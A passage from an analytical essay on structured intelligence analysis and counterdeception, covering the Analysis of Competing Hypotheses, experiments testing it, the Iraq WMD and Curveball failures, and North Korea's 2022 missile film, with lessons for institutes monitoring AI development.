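The odds of the ambush rise from about 1:10 to 49:1, a factor of almost 500. April's evidence multiplies them by only 1.1, while May's and early June's each multiply them by about 21. The probability had already reached 98% on 3 June, so this result does not depend on the sighting on 4 June.

The result does not depend much on the starting probability either. If the probability of an ambush had started at 1%, the same evidence would have raised it to 83%. The result is much more sensitive to the likelihoods, which Stech and Elsässer chose in 2004, knowing how the battle had ended. They write that their figures represent what a counterdeception analyst would have expected, but no such analyst estimated them in 1942.

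A small bias in each likelihood is enough to produce a large effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that the 17 items from before 4 June were independent and that each favoured an ambush by the same ratio:

| Likelihood ratio of each item | Probability of an ambush, starting from 9% |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9% |
| 1.1 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 69% |
| 1.3 | 90% |
| 1.44 | 98% |

A ratio of 1.1 means, for example, that an item would appear 55% of the time if there were an ambush and 50% of the time otherwise. For a ratio of 1.44, the figures would be 72% and 50%. Few people could say from experience whether the right number was 55% or 72%, and someone who knows that there was an ambush will tend to choose the higher one. Stech and Elsässer noted that the rising probability matched the Americans' growing knowledge of the Japanese plan, but this is weak support for the method because they knew that history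 when they chose the numbers.

The signs of deception that Stech and Elsässer list include heavy radio traffic in the South Pacific, the absence of carrier sightings there after 17 May, and the absence of sightings in the North Pacific until the first days of June. But the Japanese would also have seen no carriers in the north if the carriers had stayed in the south. According to War on the Rocks, which draws on Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's *Shattered Sword*, the Japanese saved their carrier aircraft for massed attacks and did little large-scale scouting with them, so their failure to see American carriers was weak evidence in either direction. Continuing radio messages without sightings were more suspicious, because a fleet can fake its radio traffic more easily than it can make its ships visible. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint in the Coral Sea in late May might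 have exposed the ruse.

The Japanese high command ordered the operation on 5 May, and the network's estimate for the previous month was a 10% chance of an ambush. The warning would have come later, while the forces were gathering or already at sea. Stech and Elsässer quote Yamamoto's term for his navy's overconfidence, "the victory disease". ACH cannot force a commander to take an unwelcome hypothesis seriously, but a written matrix would have made it harder for the umpire to remove the ambush from the war game without giving a reason.

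A Japanese analyst could have been useful with far less than 98% certainty. Estimating a 20% chance of an ambush at the end of May would have justified sending out more scout planes, a small effort compared with the loss of four carriers. Similarly, an AI monitor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a training cluster has good reason to buy another satellite image, but should not yet publish an accusation.

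## Experiments that tested these methods

In 2004 Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and ACH is among the best known. An official 2009 handbook calls it highly effective for absorbing large amounts of data. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. Historical cases like Midway cannot provide that evidence because people who study them already know the outcome. In an experiment, researchers can give the same problem to people who do not know the answer, have only some of them use ACH, and compare the results.

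### Confirmation bias and the explosion on the USS Iowa

Heuer meant ACH to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief or to give such evidence too much weight. Researchers at MITRE tested whether it does, and published the experiment in a technical report, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), and in a journal article with the same title (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008).

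The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had been intelligence analysts. All studied the 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause, but the Navy considered three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity set them off, or a sailor planted a device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the explanations. Twelve participants, chosen at random, first took a short ACH tutorial and then scored each item in a matrix as they read it. The others scored the items only at the end.

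The researchers arranged the batches so that the early evidence favoured ramming and sabotage, while the evidence as a whole slightly favoured static electricity. They measured whether people who believed in an explanation gave more weight to the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation between belief and weight was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This difference could be due to chance. People seldom mistook contrary evidence for support, but they gave it less weight. On average, both groups ended up favouring ramming, although the researchers conceded that participants may simply have judged the evidence differently than the researchers did.

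ACH appeared to help people who had never been analysts. Their correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among former analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that again could be chance. The benefit to novices is less certain than it looks, because each of these four groups contained only five or seven people and the statistical test treated each person's nine answers as separate observations. ACH also made errors more balanced. When participants saw meaning in an item that the researchers considered irrelevant to an explanation, they took it as support 61 out of 78 times without ACH and 53 out of 101 times with it.

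Later work has not found a clearer benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of evidence order in Martha Whitesmith's 2019 study, which used an intelligence scenario.

### Working analysts and the captured tribesman

Reducing confirmation bias matters little unless it leads to better answers, so Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable solution. The analysts were on a training course and had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took their organisation's half-day ACH course before the experiment, and the rest took it afterwards.

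The problem concerned a man captured at random in an invented region with four tribes. The analysts learned what share of the population each tribe made up, and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. They also learned which characteristics the man had. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that he belongs to each tribe, assuming that the characteristics are independent. The figures for the characteristics alone show what an analyst would get if she weighed all 12 perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes:

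| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the characteristics alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who ignored the base rates, as the steps of ACH allow her to, would therefore choose the Acanda, the rarest tribe and the least likely answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, went through the written work from the same experiment to see what the analysts had done:

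| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the characteristics separate the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether a changed assumption would alter the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
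| Named the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more thorough, but its answers were no better. Participants could have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time by guessing, so neither group did well.

Mandel and colleagues also compared the analysts' probabilities with the correct ones. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference could be due to chance, as ACH could plausibly have done anything from reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11. The experiment gives only weak evidence that ACH made the analysts less accurate, but fairly good evidence that it did not help much.

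ACH made analysts better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But an ACH analyst who rated the characteristics well was hardly more likely to give accurate probabilities than one who rated them poorly. Heuer's rule of counting only contradictions may be one reason. Mandel and colleagues point out that, under this rule, a hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts ranks below a hypothesis that one item mildly supports and one mildly contradicts.

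Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 analysts followed the rule of counting contradictions alone, while 19 also counted support. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which may differ from the way Heuer intended.

### Probabilities that add up to 177%

The man had to belong to exactly one of the four tribes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% for analysts who did not use ACH and 177% for those who did. Judgments that break rules like this one are called incoherent. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to about 100% in both groups. Judging the parts of a possibility separately made it seem more likely.

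This could mislead an analyst who follows the advice to add deception hypotheses to a matrix. Suppose she lists four ways a company might be hiding a training cluster and gives each a 15% probability. These add up to a 60% chance that it is hiding one, although she might have said 25% if asked about concealment in general. She can guard against this by first estimating the overall probability of deception and then dividing it among the specific versions.

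Mandel and colleagues corrected incoherent estimates mathematically after the analysts had finished. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the correction changes them to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set that adds up to 100%. This correction alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

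Much of this improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by about 13.5 points, less than the average analyst's error even after correction, and averaging random numbers also reduced the error. But the pooled analysts did beat the 25% answer, and their ranking of the tribes became more accurate as the researchers added people, which did not happen with random numbers. Each analyst seems to have had a little knowledge that averaging combined.

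In another 2020 experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin asked mock analysts for probabilities before and after they used ACH. The analysts' probabilities were less coherent than a comparison group's, and no more accurate. Pooled estimates made before using ACH were more accurate than those made after, and the gap widened as the pool grew. ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, people did this even more.

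That error is particularly dangerous when someone is trying to deceive the analyst. One false story repeated in three places will fill three rows of an ACH matrix, and ACH has no step for merging them. Pooling estimates does not solve the problem either, because it relies on different people making different mistakes, and a successful deceiver leads everyone to make the same one. An institute could benefit from having three people write down separate estimates before they discuss a case, but if all three rely on the same faked document, their average will be as wrong as the individual estimates.

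### Sources of doubtful reliability

Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence closer to what analysts see, because critics could object that real analysts never receive exact percentages that they know to be true. Each participant judged six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. In each case, participants saw a background check that rated one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and a claim from each of two informants. The informants were graded on NATO's scale for human sources, from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". About half the participants used an online version of ACH.

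The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent. For example, they asked each participant beforehand how much a given grade of informant was worth, and later calculated from the answer what that participant should have concluded. ACH gave no advantage on any test. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence, and gave different answers to cases that were identical except for swapped labels.

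The ACH group also treated uninformative evidence as though it favoured one side. If an informant has an even chance of being right when he calls the suspect a gang member, his claim should not change the analyst's estimate. A monitor who receives an anonymous tip about a secret AI project could make the same mistake by scoring the tip as consistent with the project's existence and inconsistent with its absence.

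### How well the defence of ACH holds up

Supporters of ACH can object that laboratory problems are too simple. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, it is unlikely to help with a messy one. But a matrix may be more useful when there is too much evidence to remember, and the tribe problem had only 12 items. The USS Iowa experiment had 60 items, and ACH still gave former analysts no measurable benefit, though only 12 of them took part.

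A more important limitation is that the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Of the 50 British analysts, 48 listed all four tribes, which is unsurprising because the briefing named them. At Rabta, by contrast, the benefit may have come simply from considering deception. The best remaining argument for ACH is probably that it makes analysts more likely to think of deception, and the experiments do not test this.

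Another reply is that participants had too little training. Many analysts ignored the scoring rule, which suggests that half a day may well be too short to learn eight steps. But short training can improve judgment. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that, over four years of forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training against biases made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel describe a study in which brief lessons in Bayesian reasoning raised the share of analysts whose choices always matched their own probabilities from 53% to 83%. The British analysts received the course their own organisation normally gives, so the experiment is a fair test of ACH as an agency teaches it, but weaker evidence about people who have used it for years.

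Heuer also valued ACH as a way for teams to discuss their disagreements, but most of the experiments tested individuals. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person student groups who shared an ACH matrix. All nine groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the study cannot show whether ACH reduced the bias. It does suggest that choosing team members who disagree matters more than having them share a matrix.

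The matrices did not reliably show how analysts reached their conclusions. Of the 25 analysts who used ACH, 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently to all the evidence. This weakens the last defence of the matrix, which is that it leaves an audit trail for others to follow. An institute may need such a trail to justify an accusation in public, so if it uses ACH, it should require a written explanation whenever the conclusion differs from the matrix.

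The critical studies also overlap, since Mandel co-wrote four of them and two of those four use data from the same 50 analysts. Separately, MITRE researchers found no reliable benefit for experienced analysts and Whitesmith found none in general, which makes the conclusion more secure. ACH seems to make people consider more of the evidence and think harder about which items matter, but nobody has shown that this leads to better answers, and the method may make their probabilities less coherent.

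### The missing deceiver

In the USS Iowa, tribe and graffiti experiments, nobody tried to mislead the participants. Analysts given the tribe problem were even told that the prisoner had taken a truth serum, so that suspicion would not affect the results. This is sensible for testing probability judgments but makes the experiment a poor guide to counterdeception. Some informants in the graffiti cases were unreliable, but participants were told that the three pieces of evidence were independent, whereas a deceiver would have coordinated them.

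An older experiment shows that analysts can suspect deception where there is none. As Cheikes and colleagues describe it, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts to predict which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received 45 reports, which supported the two most likely routes equally. Their confidence in their first choice tended to rise anyway, and they sometimes dismissed contrary reports as deliberate deception. They were using the idea of deception to protect a favourite hypothesis, much as Nosenko's accusers did. An analyst who suspects that a report is a plant should therefore ask whether she would have been as suspicious if it had supported her view.

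We have to look to accounting for an experiment with real deceivers. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases based on real companies. The auditors did not know that all four companies had committed fraud. Many failed to detect it, while a few succeeded consistently.

Auditors rarely encounter fraud, so they have little chance to learn to detect it at work. Johnson and colleagues argued that the few who succeeded used a method people learn from everyday deceptions. They interpreted inconsistencies in light of what the other person wanted and could have done. The auditors who failed had gaps or errors in the accounting knowledge they needed to apply this method to a company's books.

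In Whaley and Busby's ombudsman method, after noticing an odd detail, the analyst works out a deception that would explain it and could be checked. Suppose, in an example not from the study, that a manufacturer's stock of unsold goods grows much faster than its sales. One auditor notices this and attributes it to poor planning. Another also notices it, but asks what the managers would gain if the figure were false. She knows that overstating the stock lowers the reported cost of sales and so raises profit, and that the managers' bonuses depend on profit, so she asks to count the goods in the warehouse.

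Johnson and colleagues wrote a computer program that applied this reasoning, and it detected the frauds. They then built the individual auditors' errors into it, and the altered versions matched 84 of the 96 judgments that the 24 auditors had made. This is only moderate support for their explanation, because they derived the errors from the same judgments the program was supposed to reproduce.

The study also has the same weakness as Whaley's collection of battles. Every company was fraudulent, so an auditor who suspected all of them would have had a perfect score. The successful auditors may have been more perceptive or merely more suspicious, and distinguishing between the two would require including honest companies.

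The findings about knowledge are easier to apply to AI. A monitor who knows how much power and networking equipment a large training run needs can go from noticing odd numbers to making a specific claim about what a company is hiding or inventing. Someone without that knowledge can follow the same procedure without learning anything useful. An hour with a data centre engineer may therefore help a small institute more than a course on deception.

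### Language models as analysts

Institutes increasingly use language models to sort through public documents, so it matters whether the models can carry out these procedures. *Before the Action* (2026) tests 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 988 cases that require them to propose hypotheses. The models answer directly in one condition and can choose from a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology, in the other. The researchers score the answers against a rubric and in an arena that ranks the models, then check the scores against human annotators' preferences.

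The model has to generate the hypotheses itself, a step that the human experiments left out. But because the model selects its own techniques, comparing the two conditions measures the value of the whole library, not of ACH alone. Human preference is also an imperfect standard for counterdeception, because people tend to like hypotheses that sound plausible, and a competent deceiver will make the false hypothesis sound plausible.

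A language model could make the 144 estimates that ACH-CD required for Midway without fatigue, and a researcher can run it many times and compare the answers. Averaging those runs removes random variation but not the errors the model has learned, because every run shares them. A deceiver can also write text specifically to mislead models.

Testing a model's ability to detect deception is harder than testing a person's. Most models were trained on accounts of Midway and the Normandy landings, so a good result on a historical case may only show that the model has memorized the outcome. Researchers would need new or heavily disguised cases, some deceptive and some honest, and would have to count both missed deceptions and false accusations. They should also run each case with and without the ACH matrix. The same design would work for human analysts, and it would test ACH on the problem Heuer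 said he developed it for.

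## Iraq's weapons programmes and reports that were not independent

In the experiments, people counted overlapping facts twice even when nobody was trying to deceive them. American intelligence agencies made the same mistake about a government that had deceived them before. In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, they issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian investigators, searched the country and found that almost all of this was wrong.

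Three official inquiries help to explain the error. According to Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report found that the agencies had either overstated their judgments or made them without support from their own reporting. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, described what Iraq had actually been doing in *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004). The fullest account of the analysts' reasoning is *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. These inquiries are not fully independent, because the commission drew on the other two.

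| Programme | What the agencies judged in 2002 | Main evidence | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding it and could have a weapon within the decade | Purchases of aluminium tubes | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991; the tubes were probably for rockets |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | One defector, code-named Curveball | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no sign of mobile factories |
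| Chemical | Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes and had restarted production | Satellite images of tanker trucks | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Drones | Iraq probably meant them to spread biological agents | Iraq's earlier drones and an order for mapping software | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

The agencies were right that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. CNN (2004) reported that members of the Senate committee disagreed about whether analysts were pressured to reach certain conclusions. The commission found no evidence of political pressure and blamed thin evidence and poor reasoning.

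### Why analysts took missing evidence for concealment

The analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. In November 1990 they saw no coordinated nuclear weapons programme, so they judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer to one than almost anyone had expected. Before the war they had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected, Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres. The commission did not blame anyone for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

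But analysts came to treat this hypothesis as a fact that others had to disprove. Senator Jay Rockefeller, quoted in *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), complained that the agencies had taken "virtually every bit of ambiguous information" as support for it. They explained away evidence on the other side as Iraqi deception:

- The aluminium tubes had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story.
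- Curveball described trailers driving along a path at a particular site, but satellite images showed a wall across it. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.
- United Nations inspectors had searched for mobile factories for years without finding any. A CIA memorandum took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.
- Several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Intelligence officers believed that such statements were disinformation.

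The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Yet officers were already dismissing sources who contradicted the accepted view, so it is unclear how such a source could have changed the analysts' minds. Heuer's point that a deception hypothesis is almost impossible to disprove applies here to whole agencies. They even treated the inspectors' failed searches as support for the hypothesis, although a search of a country without weapons always finds nothing, so finding nothing can never make weapons more likely.

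An analyst can still consider deception as an explanation for a contradiction, provided that she accounts for how much it weakens her hypothesis. Suppose that Iraq would have built a fake wall at 5% of such sites, and that a man inventing his story would make this kind of mistake half the time. The wall is then ten times as likely if Curveball was lying as if he was telling the truth. These figures are invented, but the wall would still count against Curveball if an analyst reasonably chose 20% instead of 5%. The CIA's analysts treated a possible explanation as if it removed the contradiction.

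### Saddam's deception ran in the opposite direction

The analysts were right that Iraq was deceiving people. According to Duelfer's report, Saddam decided in the summer of 1991 to destroy his existing weapons because he wanted the United Nations to lift its economic sanctions. He kept some production capacity that he thought he could pass off as civilian, and intended to resume work later. After his capture, he also told his American interrogator that he had deliberately been ambiguous about what he had, to deter Iran.

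To end the sanctions, Saddam had to convince the United Nations that he had no weapons, but to frighten Iran he had to leave the question open. Iraqi officials therefore said, truthfully, that they had destroyed the weapons, but they obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it because they judged that thorough inspections would expose Iraq's weakness. Saddam kept the truth from his generals until late 2002, and some senior officials still believed in March 2003 that Iraq had such weapons.

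The evidence for Saddam's motive is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. It comes partly from what Saddam said as a prisoner. Duelfer warns that he cared above all about his place in history, and bluffing Iran is a more flattering explanation than confusion or fear. Duelfer also notes that the security organisations that protected Saddam's life oversaw the most sensitive weapons sites, so his guards would have resisted inspectors even if he had not been bluffing.

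On any of these accounts, obstruction was poor evidence of weapons. A government with weapons to hide would obstruct inspectors, but so would one that was bluffing or afraid of assassins. Analysts never compared these possibilities. The commission found that in twelve years the agencies had produced no paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. One senior official said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. Without that hypothesis, an ACH matrix would have pointed to hidden weapons however carefully analysts filled it in.

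The German air force had also exaggerated its strength, but with public displays. Saddam did it by hiding the fact that he had no banned weapons, which is harder to recognise because it looks like ordinary concealment. An AI start-up that refuses to let anyone visit its data centre may likewise be hiding either a large number of chips or a small one. Jones's approach of looking at wider evidence, which here would include power contracts and hiring, could help analysts tell which.

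Iraqi officials had also learned what outsiders watched. In 1994 an Iraqi minister asked why Americans always attacked buildings. Duelfer thought the question showed how well the Iraqis understood American methods. They had begun moving important equipment out of the buildings that analysts were photographing. An institute that publishes the signs it uses to recognise a training cluster similarly helps anyone who wants to hide one.

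### Curveball and the reports that seemed to confirm him

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans would not let Americans question him. His handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that most of his information was second-hand and that they had made clear they could not verify it. The Pentagon officials who distributed the reports did not try to vet him, because they thought that was the analysts' job.

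In the 1990s the agencies had written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In 2002 they wrote that it had them, and the change was largely due to Curveball. The estimate attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three others, but each had supplied only one report:

- Another asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, and took it back in October 2003.
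- A man whom an Iraqi exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, had brought to the Pentagon's attention described mobile laboratories. Officials declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.
- A fourth source mentioned fermenters on trucks and railway cars. The commission calls him problematic too, without giving the details in its public version.

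Curveball supplied about 100 of the 103 reports, and the others were too weak to support the claim without him. There is no evidence that the other three sources had copied him, so strictly the claim had more than one source.

Analysts also thought they had confirmed his account in other ways. Satellite images showed buildings where he said they were, and American contractors built equipment to his design and found that it worked. A CIA officer who doubted him objected that the images showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he could have found some of his information in public sources. She was right, because a dishonest engineer would also know where the buildings were and how to design a fermenter, so such checks have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

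Checks on his own biography would have exposed him. After the war, investigators interviewed his supervisors in Iraq and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work there began. He also said he was present at an accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. In 2004 the CIA finally questioned him about the wall, and he could not explain it. The agency withdrew his reports. It concluded that he had probably lied to stay in Germany, and found no evidence that anyone had directed him. In Stech and Elsässer's terms this was local deception, but analysts thought his story revealed what Saddam's global deception was hiding.

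Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected judgments about chemical weapons, which seemed unrelated to him. Some chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. They changed direction when his reports arrived, reasoning that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Anyone who then treated the two judgments as independent evidence of Iraq's intentions was counting his reports twice.

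After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers that looked like the mobile biological weapons factories Curveball had described. Officials showed him photographs of the trailers, and he identified some of their parts. The trailers seemed to confirm his story, but their identification as weapons factories relied partly on him. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the Iraqis had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

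Several officials who heard doubts about Curveball did not pursue them urgently because they assumed there was other evidence. A CIA division chief said that a foreign official had told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought this was "no big deal" because he could not imagine that one man was the main basis for the claim. According to the National Security Archive, both the Senate committee and the commission found that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, relied principally on Curveball's information when he told the United Nations in February 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons. Nobody had told him about the doubts.

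### What one origin does to the arithmetic

The uranium reports are an even clearer case of a single origin. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, all based on the same forged documents. Other intelligence from 1999 seemed to support the reports because it showed that an Iraqi ambassador had been planning a visit to Niger. But a forger can easily invent a deal around a real trip, so confirming the visit adds little evidence that the deal was real.

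Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a claim is true, and that a report of it is four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9. Three independent reports multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:

1/9 × 64 = 64/9, or a probability of about 88%

If all three reports come from one origin, the second and third add nothing, and the odds rise only once:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or a probability of about 31%

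Most real cases lie between these extremes, because the analyst does not know whether the reports share an origin. Assume that a report appears 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and that reports with a shared origin either all appear or all fail to appear. The probability after three reports then depends on how likely a shared origin was to begin with:

| Chance of a shared origin | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
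|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 88% |
| 10% | 20 | 69% |
| 25% | 10 | 54% |
| 50% | 6 | 41% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

Even a 10% chance that the reports share an origin reduces their combined weight as evidence by more than two-thirds. The possibility of radio deception weakened the evidence from intercepted Japanese messages before Midway for the same reason.

If an analyst had treated 100 of Curveball's reports as independent, and each had favoured his story by only 1.1 to 1, together they would have multiplied the odds that it was true by almost 14,000. A better method is to assess him once, as a single source. Suppose there was a 20% chance that, if the mobile factories existed, someone who had worked on them would reach Germany and describe them, and a 5% chance that, if they did not exist, someone would invent them. His appearance then has a likelihood ratio of 4, however many reports the Germans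 wrote. Further reports help only if they contain something that a liar could not have supplied.

### How to test whether reports are independent

The analyst tests the reports by tracing each one to its origin, asking who could have influenced it, and asking what would make them all wrong together.

An analyst counts independent sources by tracing each report to the person or instrument that made the original observation, leaving out anyone who later repeated or approved it. Several foreign intelligence services had judged Curveball's core claims to be reliable, but they were all assessing the same man. Another Iraqi defector, a chemist, had already talked to two intelligence services before he approached a third. If each service had described him differently, an analyst might have counted three defectors.

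Tracing can be quick when the documents are available. The Niger papers reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, its staff immediately saw that they were forgeries. The letterhead was wrong, and one paper dated a meeting Wednesday 7 July 2000, which any calendar would have shown was a Friday.

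Open-source analysts often cannot reach the original source because journalists protect their sources. An analyst can still ask a reporter whether the source had direct knowledge and whether the same person spoke to another newspaper. She can also look for mistakes that the reports share, like the non-existent telegram in the Nosenko case, which suggest a common origin. Matching correct details are weak evidence of one, because two honest observers will agree on what is true.

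Pressure can influence a report, as can lies. The US Department of Energy disagreed with the CIA about the aluminium tubes and was right that they were not for enriching uranium. It still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing other purchases and the Niger story. This agreement was weaker corroboration than it seemed, even though it rested on different evidence. A Department of Energy analyst told the commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding, although he denied that there had been political pressure.

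Reports from different sources can all be wrong, even if nobody has manipulated them, when they depend on the same assumption. Analysts saw signs of chemical weapons in satellite images of about 11 Iraqi sites. The most important sign was a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move such weapons. The images were genuine, but the conclusion at each site depended heavily on the belief that these trucks indicated chemical weapons. The trucks could have been carrying water or firefighting equipment, so all the sites together gave little more support for the conclusion than one site would have.

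The apparent rise in truck traffic had another common cause. In March 2002 the United States began taking many more satellite pictures of suspected sites. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, and they started to see more trucks. The commission thought that much of the increase may have come from the extra pictures. Analysts can correct for this by counting trucks per picture and comparing only sites that satellites had already photographed regularly. Monitors of AI face the same risk when they start searching job adverts in a second language or buy more frequent images of a data centre.

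Suppose that a newspaper, a research firm and a policy institute all report that a company has secretly bought 50,000 restricted AI chips:

| Question | What the analyst finds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Where does each report come from? | The institute's only source is the research firm | Three reports become two |
| Who could have influenced it? | A competitor's staff spoke to both the newspaper and the firm | The two may share an origin |
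| What would make them all wrong together? | Both worked out the number from the size of the company's model, assuming ordinary efficiency | If the company trains more efficiently, both figures are too high |

She began with three reports but may have only one, and its figure depends on a guess about efficiency. If she cannot trace the reports, the cautious choice is to count them as one, though this would give three honest reporters with separate sources less credit than they deserve. She can reduce this problem by assuming a probability that the reports share an origin, as in the earlier table, and showing readers how the conclusion changes with it.

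The test would probably not have led American analysts to the truth about Iraq. The commission thought that even a better analysis would probably have concluded that Saddam still had weapons, given his record and behaviour. Most other countries' intelligence services also believed he had them, but they were judging by the same record and behaviour, so their agreement added little evidence.

Recognising that the reports shared an origin would mainly have made analysts less certain. If an analyst began with a 60% probability that Iraq had biological weapons, three reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to 99% if they were independent, but only to 86% if they shared an origin and so counted as one report. The chance of error is about 1 in 100 in the first case and 1 in 7 in the second, a difference that should matter to a government deciding whether to go to war.

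## North Korea's 2022 missile film and the analysts who doubted it

In March 2022 North Korea showed false evidence on television, where anyone could check it, whereas few people had been able to check Curveball's story. Within a day an analyst had found incongruities of the kind Whaley predicted, and others soon showed that the film was older than North Korea claimed. The analysts did not establish which missile had flown, and people still disagree about that.

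### Two launches in eight days

The Hwasong-17 is an intercontinental missile that North Korea first paraded in October 2020. It matters mainly because it can carry more than the older Hwasong-15, which had flown once, in November 2017, and could already reach the whole continental United States. According to *North Korea's March 24 ICBM Launch* (2022), an article on the North Korea website 38 North, analysts expected the Hwasong-17 to deliver about 1,700 kg to any part of the United States, compared with 1,000 kg for the Hwasong-15. That might allow it to carry several warheads.

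North Korea had already misled people about this missile. Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test* (2022) recounts that North Korea launched rockets on 27 February and 5 March and described the launches as tests for a reconnaissance satellite. On 10 March the United States announced that both had involved a new intercontinental missile.

At 9.30 a.m. on 16 March another missile took off near Pyongyang's airport and exploded less than 20 km up, scattering debris over the capital. North Korea said nothing about it. At 2.34 p.m. on 24 March a missile from almost the same place climbed to about 6,200 km and came down in the sea some 1,080 km away. The next day state television broadcast a heavily edited 16-minute film in which Kim Jong Un oversaw the launch of a Hwasong-17.

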